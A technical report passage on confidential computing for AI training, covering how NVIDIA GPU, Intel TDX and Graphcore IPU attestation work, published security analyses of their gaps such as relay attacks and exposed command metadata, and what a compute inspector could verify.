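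NVIDIA's published documents differ on which processor produces the attestation report. It is SEC2 according to the company's patents, but the Foundation Security Processor according to one of its presentations. Gu and colleagues could not determine which is correct. They note that it makes no difference to a user, since both processors are inside the part of the GPU that a user has to trust anyway. That is true for a tenant who already trusts NVIDIA. An inspector who worries that a state could pressure the company would want to know which processor holds the signing key and what code can reach it.

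The 64 records describe only part of the GPU. NVIDIA measures the firmware and selected important registers that show whether the GPU has completed its confidential configuration. Measuring every register and all of the memory would produce an enormous amount of data, most of it with no stable value to compare against. Some records log security events, errors or user choices. NVIDIA can't publish expected values for these, so the verifier needs its own rules for them.

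These rules should cover settings like the developer mode, CC-DevTools, which keeps encryption on but re-enables the GPU's performance counters. Full confidential mode disables these counters because they could reveal how a program behaves. A tenant might accept a GPU in developer mode for testing but refuse it for a run on hospital data.

### Programs, weights, data and results

All of these records describe the GPU itself. The virtual machine sends the compiled programs (CUDA kernels), starting weights and batches of training data only after the release step. The GPU decrypts them and runs the kernels without adding any of this to its report.

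If every GPU in the example cluster returns 64 records, an inspector receives 65,536 records. None of the records depends on whether the cluster trained the declared 70-billion-parameter model, trained a different model, or spent the month answering customers' questions.

The report doesn't cover the results either. When the GPU returns data to the virtual machine, it attaches an authentication tag to the ciphertext so that the virtual machine can detect changes made in transit. But both compute the tag with the same secret key, so the virtual machine could have produced it without the GPU. Even a complete recording of the traffic therefore wouldn't prove to an inspector that a particular GPU computed a particular checkpoint. Evidence about the program and its results has to come from software in the virtual machine, whose initial state the CPU's report covers.

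### Memory behind a firewall

The weights and gradients are unencrypted in the GPU's memory during training, so NVIDIA protects them by controlling access to that memory. In confidential mode, the GPU turns most of its memory (90 percent, in an example from Gu and colleagues) into a compute protected region. A firewall blocks the host from reading or writing this region over PCI Express, and other GPUs cannot reach it directly. The remaining memory stays open, and encrypted data can pass through it.

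The GPU also has to prevent its own engines from carrying data out. Once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, it faults on any access to memory outside that region. Data can leave only through hardware that encrypts it first. NVIDIA adapted the idea from copy protection for films. Earlier GPUs kept decoded video in a memory region, and only the display hardware could send it out.

NVIDIA leaves the GPU's high-bandwidth memory unencrypted because it is in the same package as the processor. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside it, which NVIDIA considers highly impractical and leaves out of the threat model. A CPU's connection to its memory modules, by contrast, runs across the motherboard, where an attacker can insert an interposer. Leaving the memory unencrypted also lets the GPU use it at full speed. This fits the measurements by Asad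 and Grunseid, who attributed the slowdown in training to encrypted traffic between GPUs.

Because the GPU memory holds no ciphertext, an observer can't use it to build the kind of dictionary that threatens CPU memory. But its protection depends entirely on the access controls. If a flaw in the firewall let the host read a protected address, the host would see the unencrypted weights, whereas a similar flaw on an AMD server might expose only ciphertext.

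An operator can detach a GPU from one virtual machine and assign it to another, and the old tenant's data and keys might still be in its memory. The GPU therefore deletes its session keys and wipes its memory during a reset, before the memory becomes visible to the rest of the server.

### Which threats NVIDIA includes

Nertney and Mandakolathur list five kinds of attack that confidential mode should withstand and two that it does not address. The table adds the main defence or an example for each.

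| Threat | NVIDIA's position | Main defence or example |
|---|---|---|
| Software attacks | In scope | The firewall blocks protected memory and most control registers |
| Basic physical attacks | In scope | Encryption defeats a bus analyser on PCI Express |
| Software rollback | In scope | The report lets a verifier refuse outdated firmware |
| Cryptographic attacks | In scope | Every message uses a new starting value, and the software replaces keys before these run out |
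| Data rollback and replay | In scope | Both ends count messages, so an old one fails to decrypt |
| Sophisticated physical attacks | Out of scope | Opening the package to probe its memory connections |
| Denial of service | Out of scope | Cutting power to the GPU or removing the card |

The traffic between CPU and GPU has stronger protection than the CPU's own memory. NVIDIA encrypts this traffic using AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. Each message uses a different 96-bit starting value, so the same plaintext sent twice gives two unrelated ciphertexts. The receiver computes the next starting value from its own count and ignores any value the sender supplies. If an attacker records a message and resends it, the authentication check fails because the receiver's count has advanced. The memory encryption in Intel's and AMD's server processors has no such counters.

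In confidential mode, an NVIDIA GPU also blocks the server's management controller from reaching tenant data and lets it read only anonymous information about the card's health. The GPU disables JTAG, an interface that engineers use to debug chips.

Nertney and Mandakolathur say that one of NVIDIA's goals is to prevent interposers on PCI Express and the main memory bus from leaking data or code. NVIDIA can pursue this goal on PCI Express, where its own encryption applies, but it relies on CPU vendors to protect main memory. Intel and AMD exclude interposers on the memory bus from their threat models. Training data passes through main memory on its way to the GPU, so a tenant cannot rely on the goal being met there.

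According to the same white paper's description of the link, "Any request or response that enters or exits the GPU must be encrypted." An outside team has examined what crosses the link in practice.

### An outside examination of the H100

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University examined the SXM5 server version of the H100, passed through to a confidential virtual machine under the KVM hypervisor, and presented the work at MLSys 2026. NVIDIA publishes source code for its kernel drivers but for little else in the system, so the team modified those drivers to record their exchanges with the GPU. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile operator would. To follow the closed CUDA software, they replaced the OpenSSL encryption library it calls with a version that logged each call. For the rest, they compared NVIDIA's patents, talks and forum posts,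 and they label their remaining guesses as speculation.

The team first tested the firewall around the control registers, which a host normally uses to configure a GPU. These registers appear to the host as a 16-megabyte range of addresses. The team read the whole range four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, on one H100 in normal mode and another in confidential mode.

| Result of the read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
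|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall blocks most of what a host could otherwise read. The number of fields with a readable value fell from roughly 333,000 in normal mode to 1,042, a reduction of 99.7 percent. This count is more informative than the summary in Gu and colleagues' conference slides, which says that 99.78 percent of the control registers are hidden. The zeros are weak evidence of hiding, since most of the addresses also gave an error or a zero in normal mode.

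It is harder to tell whether the remaining 1,042 fields matter. An operator needs some of them to manage the card, and a readable register is not in itself a leak. But NVIDIA has not documented what they contain, and Gu and colleagues ask it to explain why each has to stay visible. The test also covered only reads, so it can't show whether the host can write to any of these registers. Write access would matter more to an inspector than read access.

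The team then traced six paths that carry data and commands between the virtual machine and the GPU. They found that NVIDIA protects the contents on most of these paths but leaves some of the surrounding information exposed.

| Path | Protection | What remains exposed to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GPU System Processor | Encrypted contents | Queue positions, sequence numbers and command headers |
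| Memory transfers through the GPU System Processor | Encrypted contents | How long each transfer takes |
| Reports of memory faults | Encrypted contents | The position of the newest entry in the fault log |
| Unified virtual memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU memory as needed | Signed set-up commands, encrypted working commands | The set-up commands, their queue pointers and their completion signals |
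| Commands to erase memory | Signed, without encryption | The commands and their completion signals |
| CUDA programs and their data | Encrypted, by inference | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The driver's command queue shows how a host could exploit such information. The queue is in shared memory, along with a table of 129 addresses that shows where its parts are. The table begins at the start of a memory page and its first entry is its own address, so a host can find it among many gigabytes by checking one value in every 4,096 bytes until a value equals the address where it is stored. The host can then follow the table's addresses to each command's header, which is unencrypted. The number of elements listed in the header can reveal the type of command with high accuracy.

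The host can also change the pointers that mark which command comes next. Gu and colleagues argue that an attacker could use this to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands that the attacker cannot read, and they call this a possible partial loss of integrity. NVIDIA's message counters should limit the damage, since a command that arrives out of turn ought to fail its authentication check. The attacker would then stop the run, which the operator can do anyway, but not alter its result. The researchers infer the risk from the layout of the queue, and a demonstration on a real workload would be much stronger evidence.

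Timing reveals less. The team recorded 4,394 transfers between the driver and the GPU System Processor over the life of one virtual machine, 453 of them reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so an observer could tell large transfers from small ones. Among the small ones, the fixed time needed to issue the command hid most of the difference. Gu and colleagues recommend making these operations all take the same time or adding random delays. NVIDIA doesn't include timing in either of its two threat lists.

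SEC2 can decrypt and verify data but cannot encrypt it, so the signals it sends when it finishes a task are unprotected. The host cannot forge an erasure command, because SEC2 checks the signature on each one, but it could tamper with the signal that the erasure is complete. In principle, the driver might then treat memory as clean too early. Unified virtual memory has a similar gap. A host could point SEC2 to a different list of set-up commands, although SEC2 would still reject any command without a valid signature.

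Training relies most on the path through CUDA software, which was also the hardest for Gu and colleagues to observe. This software sends the GPU its kernels, weights and data, along with the arguments and launch settings for every operation. The team saw it fetch two groups of keys from the driver, one for SEC2 and one for the copy engines, and call the encryption library, but they could not follow how it used the keys inside the closed code. It is reasonable to infer that the copy engines' keys protect the weights and the training data, and nothing in the study contradicts this. It is less certain how the launch settings reach the GPU, because the team's account describes what a secure design would have to do, and only NVIDIA can confirm that its software does it.

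In their slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that confidential mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". This contradicts the white paper's claim that everything entering or leaving the GPU is encrypted, though the researchers found no exposed weights or training data. A developer with a secret training method has some reason for concern, because the types and timing of commands could reveal something about how its program works. An inspector cares more about integrity than secrecy, and so would be more concerned about the unprotected pointers and signals, through which the owner could interfere without touching the virtual machine.

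These results come from a simpler setup than the example cluster, with one H100 serving one virtual machine instead of eight B200s joined by NVLink. The firmware also differs between the two generations. The findings about shared memory may still apply, because Gu and colleagues report, citing the release notes for driver 590, that both generations still passed their data through bounce buffers, the shared memory areas that hold encrypted data in transit. Blackwell's hardware can also encrypt the PCI Express link directly, which makes these buffers unnecessary. Linux added initial support for this in version 6.19, in February 2026, but needs further additions before a virtual machine can use it fully.

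Gu and colleagues reported all of their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but no public reply has been found. As of 30 August 2026, the recent entries in NVIDIA's published list of credited researchers did not name them. This is weak evidence about what NVIDIA thinks of the findings, because the company may regard visible metadata as a design limit rather than a flaw to fix. NVIDIA has changed one practice that the researchers describe, in which older drivers signed erasure commands with a key that also served another purpose. Newer drivers have two keys reserved for erasure. One signs the commands, and the other could encrypt them, but the drivers that Gu and colleagues examined did not yet use it.

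## How is a GPU's report tied to the machine that uses the GPU?

A valid CPU quote and a valid GPU report can come from different machines. The owner of the example cluster could give an inspector a quote from a virtual machine in one building and a report from a B200 in another. Each signature would chain to the right manufacturer's root certificate, and all the measurements would match their reference values. But neither document would identify the device described in the other, because the quote covers a processor and the software it launched, while the report covers a GPU and its firmware.

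### Why the claim about the GPU depends on the CPU

The connection has to come from software inside the virtual machine. The usual argument for trusting it runs as follows.

1. A fresh CPU quote shows that a genuine processor launched a virtual machine with known initial contents.
2. Those contents include NVIDIA's driver and a program that checks GPU reports, or else code that verifies both before loading them.
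3. The driver opened an SPDM session with a GPU, and only those two hold the session's keys.
4. The checking program obtained a report from the GPU at the other end of that session and approved it before marking the GPU as ready.
5. Everything the virtual machine then encrypted with those keys went to a genuine GPU in confidential mode.

A remote verifier can check step 1 from the quote and step 2 against a known build. It cannot observe steps 3 and 4, but it accepts them because the code that performs them is known and would have stopped if a check had failed.

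Step 4 works only if the GPU that produced the report is also the one in the session with the driver. A hostile host could answer the driver's key exchange itself and fetch a report from a genuine GPU elsewhere. SPDM lets a device sign the key exchange with its certified key, which the host does not have, but the result of the signature check is available only to the driver.

Gu and colleagues therefore treat the confidential virtual machine as a critical part of the GPU's trusted computing base. The virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU, so anyone who compromises it also defeats the GPU's protection. With StackWarp, for example, a host could run its own code in the guest's kernel, where NVIDIA's driver holds the session keys, and the GPU would still produce accurate reports. In the example cluster, a successful attack on a server's virtual machine would undermine the claims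 about all eight of its GPUs.

The driver supplies three of the five certificates in the GPU's chain, including the root. NVIDIA's verifier discards that root and uses its own copy, so a dishonest driver can't pass off a chain it made itself as NVIDIA's. The driver could still give the session keys to the host without changing anything in the GPU's report.

### Relay attacks

In a relay attack, someone answers a request for evidence by passing it to a genuine device elsewhere and returning that device's reply. The reply is authentic and fresh, so stricter checks of its signature and age don't help. A cluster's owner could run undeclared work on one GPU while an idle GPU supplies the report. Researchers have shown that a borrowed GPU report can be used after a physical attack on the CPU side.

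The same problem arises when a client connects to a confidential virtual machine over a network. Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, examined ways of combining attestation with TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic. The analysis used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and compared seven choices of what the attested machine might put in its report's free field. Two of the choices show how a relay gets through:

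- *A nonce alone.* The attacker forwards the client's nonce to a genuine machine and returns the resulting report. The client accepts it and opens its secure channel to the attacker.
- *A public key alone.* The report now names a key, so the attacker needs the matching private key. It may have leaked through a bug, or someone outside the virtual machine may have had access to it from the start.

Sardar found that every implementation that attests during the TLS handshake is vulnerable, including one at Meta that had been through an extensive outside security review. One of the resulting CVEs, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity. According to Sardar, the core problem is that these designs tie the evidence to a server that the client has not yet authenticated. A machine that attests after the handshake can tie its report to the keys that will protect the client's data. Sardar knows of no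 attacks on this approach, but that doesn't prove none exist.

The same reasoning applies to a CPU and its GPUs. A verifier has three main ways to tie their reports together, but each still allows a relay attack.

| Remedy | What it ties together | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| One nonce for the CPU and the GPU | Both reports to the same request | Forward the nonce to a GPU elsewhere |
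| A hash of a session key in the CPU report | The report to whoever holds that key | Relay the report, after obtaining the private key |
| A list of expected GPU identities | The GPU report to particular chips | Let a listed GPU answer while an unlisted one does the work |

A verifier can use all of them at once. The list is especially useful for a large cluster. In the example, the reports should contain 1,024 different identities, and if one identity appeared under two servers, that GPU would have answered twice. Someone has to compile the list from purchase records or an inspection. Even then, the verifier knows only that a listed GPU signed a report on request. To conclude that this GPU also did the work, the verifier needs the five-step argument, which requires knowing the guest software.

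### One token for the CPU and its GPUs

Intel and NVIDIA offer a joint service that checks both kinds of evidence for a TDX virtual machine with up to eight GPUs (Intel, 2026). Intel's documentation, dated 16 June, lists the H100 and B200 as supported.

1. Client software in the virtual machine collects the CPU quote and a report from each GPU, and sends them to Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service.
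2. Intel's service verifies the quote and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.
3. NVIDIA's service compares the reports with its reference values and returns a signed token, a small file listing the results.
4. Intel's service checks the certificate on NVIDIA's token, copies the results into a larger token and signs that.

The example cluster would need 128 such tokens, one for each server. In Intel's sample, the CPU section gives the launch and run-time measurements, the patch status, and a nonce and public key from the virtual machine. The GPU section has one overall result, followed by each GPU's model, unique identity, driver version, VBIOS version and the outcome of each check. Both GPUs in the sample returned the same nonce.

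A valid composite token includes results for both the CPU and the GPUs, but the virtual machine may never have used those GPUs. In the sample, the data that the virtual machine added to its own evidence contain no information about GPUs. Intel's documentation also allows the GPU to be in a different server from the virtual machine, as long as the GPU's driver runs in that server. The guest software therefore still has to check that the virtual machine uses the GPUs covered by the token.

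The customer writes the rules for accepting a token. Intel lists the GPU's unique identity among the fields these rules can use, but none of its sample rules checks that identity against a list. The samples check models, versions and test results, so a customer who copied them would accept any GPU of the right model with the right firmware, wherever it was.

In the sample token, the overall GPU result is positive, but the CPU section gives the platform's status as "OutOfDate" and lists six Intel security advisories. Someone who read only the overall result would miss both. The token's signature confirms that Intel's service produced these findings, not that the machine is fit to use.

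Anyone who relies on the token alone must trust the two companies' online services as well as their chips. A bug, a break-in or a government order could cause the services to misreport a result. Intel can instead run a local verifier for the GPU reports, but the verifier still fetches reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA, so it mainly protects against an outage. Without the local verifier, Intel issues no token when NVIDIA's service is down.

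Intel also offers attestation of GPUs alone, but calls this incomplete because the CPU's protected environment has to establish trust in the GPU and manage the data sent to it.

### The CENSUS evaluation

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) tested whether a user could build a complete chain of evidence on a commercial cloud. CENSUS, a security company based in Athens, used early-access Google Cloud machines that combined TDX on Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors with NVIDIA H100s. Intel's composite method did not work there in April 2025 because of compatibility issues, so the team connected the two kinds of evidence itself:

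1. The client sends a nonce to a server program in the virtual machine. The program creates a new key pair and a certificate containing the nonce.
2. The program obtains a TDX quote that includes the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
3. The client checks the quote's signature, measurements, nonce and hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted web connection and confirms that the server presents the same certificate.
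5. The server program checks that the GPU is in confidential mode, out of developer mode and ready for work. It then attests the GPU, using a nonce that it generates itself, and returns a token.
6. The client checks the token with NVIDIA's service and uploads its work over the same connection.

The certificate ties the connection to the CPU quote, but according to Sardar's analysis, only while the private key stays inside the virtual machine. Nothing comparable ties the GPU to the quote. The client doesn't choose the GPU's nonce, so it relies on the server program for both the origin and the freshness of the GPU report. Relying on the server program may be enough for a tenant who wrote it.

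The main attestation steps worked as expected. CENSUS also tried to establish where the reference values came from, with mixed results.

| Component | What CENSUS could confirm |
|---|---|
| Intel's enclave that signs TDX quotes | Rebuilt from source, with a matching hash |
| One run-time register, for an Ubuntu image | Predicted exactly |
| Google's guest firmware | Measurement reproduced with Google's tool, but no source code available |
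| Intel's TDX module | No official way to rebuild it and compare the hash |

The GPU's report covers the firmware that the driver loads onto the card, but not the driver itself. CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could tamper with the SPDM session while the GPU's report stayed correct. Evidence about the driver therefore has to come from the CPU side, for instance from a measured kernel that checks every file on the system disk against known hashes.

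On CENSUS's own machines, a script installed the NVIDIA driver at first boot, after the processor had taken the launch measurement. Unless measured code checks what such a script installs, two machines with different drivers can produce the same launch measurement. CENSUS also found that driver version 565, newer than the recommended 550, crashed the guest's kernel, so a user could not simply install the latest driver.

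CENSUS found that Intel's certification service can derive the private key that certifies a platform's quote-signing key, so Intel could sign a false quote that passes every certificate check. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but it matters more to an inspector who worries about a state's influence over Intel. CENSUS also reported a bug in Intel Trust Authority and describes the bug as non-malicious. It recommends that clients compare each token with the original quote instead of relying on the service's result.

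These tests are from April 2025 and cover preview hardware at one cloud provider. According to Intel's June 2026 documentation, composite attestation supports some unnamed cloud providers, so the compatibility problem may no longer exist.

### Letting the GPU into private memory

In all the arrangements so far, the GPU cannot access the virtual machine's private memory, so data reach it in encrypted form through a bounce buffer. Gu and colleagues point out that this adds work and complicates the software, since its developers must decide which items to protect and may miss some. For example, the researchers found command headers exposed on the H100.

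Two parts of the PCI Express standard offer an alternative. TDISP specifies how a virtual machine admits a device into its trusted computing base, and IDE encrypts the link to that device. Intel's version is TDX Connect, which Intel describes as the CPU side of TDISP 1.0, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. In both, a trusted component on the CPU side, called the TEE security manager, communicates with a counterpart inside the device.

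The procedure has six stages. The names of the three states come from *PCI/TSM*, a set of Linux patches for this purpose.

1. *Authentication.* The host starts the process, and the security manager opens an SPDM session with the device and obtains its certificates and measurements.
2. *Link encryption.* The security manager and the device install IDE keys at the two ends of the link. From then on, the hardware encrypts the traffic.
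3. *Assignment.* The host assigns the device, or one of its interfaces, to a virtual machine. The interface is in the UNLOCKED state, and the host can still configure it.
4. *Locking.* The virtual machine asks for the LOCKED state, in which the host should no longer be able to change the settings that matter for security.
5. *Evaluation.* The virtual machine examines the device's identity, measurements and settings.
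6. *Admission.* If it accepts them, it moves the interface to the RUN state. The device can now read and write the private memory that the virtual machine has opened to it.

Locking has to come before evaluation. Otherwise the host could wait until the virtual machine had approved a setting and then change it.

During operation on Intel's platform, a T-bit on each packet marks whether the traffic is trusted. The processor's address-translation unit limits the device to the memory of the virtual machine that accepted it. AMD's address-translation unit keeps a table of each device's security attributes for the same purpose.

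The host's operating system could run the same protocols and install the encryption keys itself. According to a merge message in the Linux kernel, the security manager does this instead so that a confidential virtual machine can later have the manager certify the device. The virtual machine would have no reason to trust a certification from the host. The security manager is firmware on a separate processor on AMD's platform, and the TDX module on Intel's.

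TDISP therefore strengthens the weakest part of the five-step argument. The CPU vendor's code authenticates the device at the other end of the link, so the virtual machine no longer depends entirely on NVIDIA's driver to authenticate it. A remote inspector gains less, because the security manager gives its evidence to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision and has to pass the result on. If the owner wrote the guest software, the inspector still has to trust or examine that software.

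| | Bounce buffer | TDISP with IDE |
|---|---|---|
| Where the GPU fetches data | Shared memory | The virtual machine's private memory |
| What encrypts the data in transit | NVIDIA's software and the GPU's engines | Hardware at both ends of the link |
| What authenticates the GPU | Software in the virtual machine | The security manager, with a final check by the virtual machine |
| What a malicious GPU can reach | Only what the virtual machine sends it | Any private memory open to it |

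The last row shows the drawback of direct access. With a bounce buffer, a GPU with malicious firmware can steal or alter the work it receives, but it can't reach into the virtual machine's memory to take an unrelated key or change the program. After the GPU is admitted under TDISP, it may be able to do both, depending on how much memory the virtual machine has opened. Claims about the GPU already depend on the CPU. With direct access, the virtual machine's integrity also depends on the GPU's firmware, which outsiders cannot inspect, and on which version of it the verifier accepts.

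### Support in late 2026

NVIDIA's data-center GPUs still depended on bounce buffers in the most recent release notes that cover the subject, those for driver 580 in August 2025. The notes list only bounce-buffer modes for Hopper and the B200 (NVIDIA, 2025). Gu and colleagues noted that driver 590 still used bounce buffers on both generations. The driver 580 notes also limit each confidential virtual machine to one B200, though Asad and Grunseid later ran eight together under driver 595.

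NVIDIA lists regular key replacement among its defences against cryptographic attacks, but according to the notes for driver 580, the B200's confidential mode did not yet support it. Hopper's eight-GPU mode had the same limitation, and a user could get new keys only by shutting down the virtual machine and starting another. Replacing keys during a month-long training run this way means interrupting the run and repeating attestation.

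Linux support is arriving in pieces. The table gives the latest state in the public record as of October 2026.

| Component | State |
|---|---|
| Common framework in Linux | Initial link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19 (February 2026) |
| AMD SEV-TIO, host side | First phase in the main kernel |
| AMD SEV-TIO, guest side | Patches posted in February 2026 |
| Intel TDX Connect, link encryption | Patches posted in March 2026 and still under review in July |
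| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Bounce buffers only, as of driver 590 |

AMD is further along. The Linux kernel's *crypto/ccp* code lets the host use AMD's security processor to open SPDM sessions and manage encrypted links. The guest's part is in a separate patch series, also titled *PCI/TSM*, based on a staging version of the kernel. It would let the guest treat the memory regions listed in the device's TDISP report as encrypted.

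For Intel, *PCI/TSM* (Xu, 2026) is a series of 31 patches submitted on 27 March and aimed at Linux 7.1, a target Xu calls "quite aggressive". The patches cover only link encryption, which Xu describes as a prerequisite for assigning trusted devices. Xu outlined the host's remaining work in 2025 in *Host side (KVM/VFIO/IOMMUFD) support for TDISP using TSM*. One small part of the foundation, *coco/tdx-host* (Gao, 2026), reached a development branch for Intel and AMD processors in June. It creates a software device to represent the TDX module, because TDX has no physical device that could act as the security manager. A reviewer was still commenting on that part of Xu's series in July, in a reply titled *coco/tdx-host*.

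Operators can run modified kernels, so a cloud provider could be using Intel's patches before they reach the main Linux kernel. NVIDIA's notes for driver 580, for example, call for a vendor's fork of Linux 6.12 on TDX hosts. Direct access would still require matching support in NVIDIA's driver and firmware. An inspector visiting the example cluster, which has B200s and Intel hosts, should therefore expect bounce buffers unless the owner can show a working alternative. The inspector should also ask for evidence that measured guest software checked each GPU.

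## Can an accelerator be attested without trusting the host CPU?

With NVIDIA's GPUs, a remote verifier still depends on the confidential virtual machine that runs the driver. If an accelerator could communicate directly with the verifier, the trusted computing base could exclude the host's processor, hypervisor and driver.

In a GPU server, software on the host decides which operation runs next and on which data, so an attacker who controls that software can change the result even if everything sent to the accelerator is encrypted. GuardNN, an academic design, lets a remote user open an encrypted channel straight to the accelerator. According to Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023), in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, an attacker who controls the CPU can still tamper with GuardNN's schedule of instructions, so the design cannot guarantee a correct result. Their team, from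 Microsoft and the British chip company Graphcore, built an accelerator that does not take its schedule from the host.

### Graphcore's trusted extensions

Graphcore's Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU) has 1,472 small cores called tiles, each with its own on-chip memory, for a total of about 900 megabytes. Graphcore's compiler fixes in advance what each tile does and when, including every transfer between the chip and the host. The compiled program therefore contains the whole schedule, so a verifier that checks the program's hash also checks the schedule.

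The IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX) add a root of trust and a set of encryption engines. The root of trust is a separate microcontroller on the IPU's circuit board. The first time it starts, it generates a random secret, stores it and permanently blocks all later layers of firmware from reading it. Graphcore never learns the secret. The microcontroller derives its signing key from this secret and from measurements of its firmware, and a chain of certificates connects the key to Graphcore's root certificate. Because Graphcore issues these certificates, it could in principle certify a key that belongs to no IPU.

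The encryption engines are on the chip, between the PCI Express link and the tiles, and run at the link's full speed. Software divides code and data into frames of up to one kilobyte, each with an initialization vector (IV) and an authentication tag. An engine detects altered frames, but it would accept an old frame or one in the wrong place. The tile therefore checks the frame's IV, which identifies the data stream and the frame's position in it, against the value it expects. The compiler must never reuse an IV under the same key, because this would break the encryption.

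Consider again the hospital group with patient scans and the developer with a model to train on them. With ITX, they could train the model on a cloud server without a CPU TEE:

1. *Preparation.* The developer compiles the training program on its own trusted computer. The compiler also produces a job manifest, which contains the program's hash. The hospital compiles the same source and checks that it gets the same manifest.
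2. *Encryption.* The developer encrypts the program and starting weights, and the hospital encrypts the scans. Each uses its own keys and uploads the result to the server.
3. *Isolation.* At the host's request, the root of trust switches the IPU into trusted mode, erases the tiles' memory and measures the configuration registers. The host can no longer reach the memory or the registers. The only way out of this mode is a reset, which erases the memory and keys.
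4. *Report.* The root of trust signs a report with the register measurements, a measurement of the manifest, the fingerprints of both parties' certificates and a fresh public key.
5. *Key release.* Both parties check the report and send their keys, encrypted for the root of trust. They can then go offline.
6. *Loading.* The root of trust puts the keys into the encryption engines and a small loader onto each tile. The loaders fetch the encrypted program from the host's memory.
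7. *Training.* The engines decrypt data on the way in and encrypt checkpoints on the way out. At the end, the IPU encrypts the trained model for the recipients that the manifest names.

The report in step 4 covers the training program through the manifest, whereas NVIDIA's report covers only the GPU's firmware and settings. An inspector could tell from the step 4 report which program the owner had declared to the chip and which parties had supplied data. The certificates do not identify the data itself, so the inspector would need other evidence of what the hospital or any other supplier had encrypted.

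ITX moves much of the trust from the software that runs a job to the software that compiles it. The machine-learning framework and the compiler must translate the developer's script correctly. By comparing manifests, the parties can detect a compiler that one of them has altered, but not a bug in the version they all use. The host can still stop a job. It might also restart one from an old checkpoint, because the design has no trusted storage to record which checkpoint is the latest.

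### What the prototype showed

Vaswani and colleagues tested ITX on a real chip, but on a development board that Graphcore did not intend to sell. They trained three image classifiers of different sizes on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images, using one IPU at reduced speed. Protection increased training time by 58 percent for the smallest model and by 3 percent for the largest (from 1,089 to 1,123 seconds). Almost all of the added time came from setting up and closing down the protected environment, and only 4 percent of it came from encryption during the run. A fixed delay of about half a minute would be negligible in a month-long run.

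The ITX paper also reports that the protected IPU trained 13 to 17 times faster than a 48-core virtual machine under SEV-SNP. This gap is mostly due to accelerators being faster than CPUs, so it is of little use for comparing ITX with a protected GPU.

Unlike the full design, the prototype supported only one IPU, could not securely resume an interrupted job, and did not check the program's hash after decrypting it. Without the hash check, the manifest in the report is weaker evidence of what ran, although the engines still rejected any frame altered without the key.

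For large models, the restriction to one IPU matters most. Holding the example model's 1.12 terabytes on chip would take more than 1,200 IPUs. The links between IPUs carry unencrypted data, which an attacker with physical access could tamper with. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022), the team's earlier preprint, also acknowledges that such an attacker could take the encryption keys from the wiring between the root of trust and the IPU. The team proposes putting the root of trust on the IPU itself and adding encryption engines to the links. Until those changes are made, the owner of a cluster could defeat the protection by probing the circuit board, without opening a chip package.

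The preprint describes a second weakness, in the firmware. One updatable layer of the root of trust holds the key that gives the card its permanent identity. A malicious version of this layer could use the key to impersonate other firmware, but it would need Graphcore's signature to run. The signature requirement protects adequately against a cloud administrator, but less well against a state that could pressure Graphcore. The team designed a version in which this layer never receives the key, but left it out of the prototype to keep the permanent code simple.

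ITX shows that an accelerator can be built to work without a trusted CPU, but it is unclear whether Graphcore ever sold a board with it. The GC200 chip contains the ITX circuits, but they are useless without the root of trust on the board. Vaswani and colleagues wrote in 2023 that significant work remained before production. Techzine reports that Graphcore's revenue fell 46 percent in 2022, that a deal with Microsoft fell through, and that by the end of 2023 the company appeared to be months from bankruptcy. SoftBank bought it in July 2024, according to *UK AI Chip Designer Graphcore Acquired by SoftBank Group* (2024), a notice from Graphcore's law firm, Orrick.

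### Graviton and SAGE keep an enclave on the host

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018), a GPU design proposed before ITX, changes the GPU's command processor, which receives commands from the host. The command processor controls access to the GPU's resources, so that the driver, operating system and hypervisor cannot interfere with a protected program. The design leaves the GPU's cores, memory controller and address-translation unit unchanged.

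A Graviton GPU still takes its commands from the host, so the software that issues them has to be trustworthy. Volos and colleagues put that software in an SGX enclave, which adds the CPU to the trusted computing base. They had no GPU with the modified command processor, so they emulated the new features on ordinary NVIDIA cards and measured an overhead of 17 to 33 percent, mainly from encryption. Emulation can give a fair estimate of the overhead, but it cannot show whether a manufactured chip would resist attack.

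Later researchers found two gaps in this approach. Graviton protects each command separately, but a neural network's layers depend on one another, so a host that reorders or inserts commands could still change the outcome. In *Telekine* (2020), Hunt, Jia and colleagues argued that proposals for GPU TEEs did not address side channels, and they demonstrated an attack that exploits one. ITX's fixed schedule reduces this problem because an observer can time a whole batch of training data but not the network's individual layers.

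Most GPUs have no signing key, including NVIDIA's A100, the data-center GPU before the H100. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to attest an A100 purely in software. The paper claims that this protects the code, the data and the computation even when malicious code is running on both the CPU and the GPU. It also counts the lack of a hardware secret as an advantage, because attackers have extracted such secrets before.

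Without a key, software-based attestation generally relies on timing to distinguish the right program on the right GPU from an imitation. The verifier sends a random challenge, and the device must compute a checksum over its own program and memory before a deadline. The checksum code is so tightly optimized that any version altered to hide a change should take longer.

Suppose an A100 takes 100 milliseconds to run the genuine code and 110 to run a tampered version, and the verifier allows 105. If the owner secretly runs the tampered version on a GPU that is 15 percent faster, it finishes in about 96 milliseconds and passes. Overclocking the A100 might have the same effect, as might splitting the checksum computation among several GPUs, and a cluster's owner has many fast GPUs available. The method therefore depends on the verifier knowing the hardware and its clock speed, but the hardware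 is what an inspector wants to establish.

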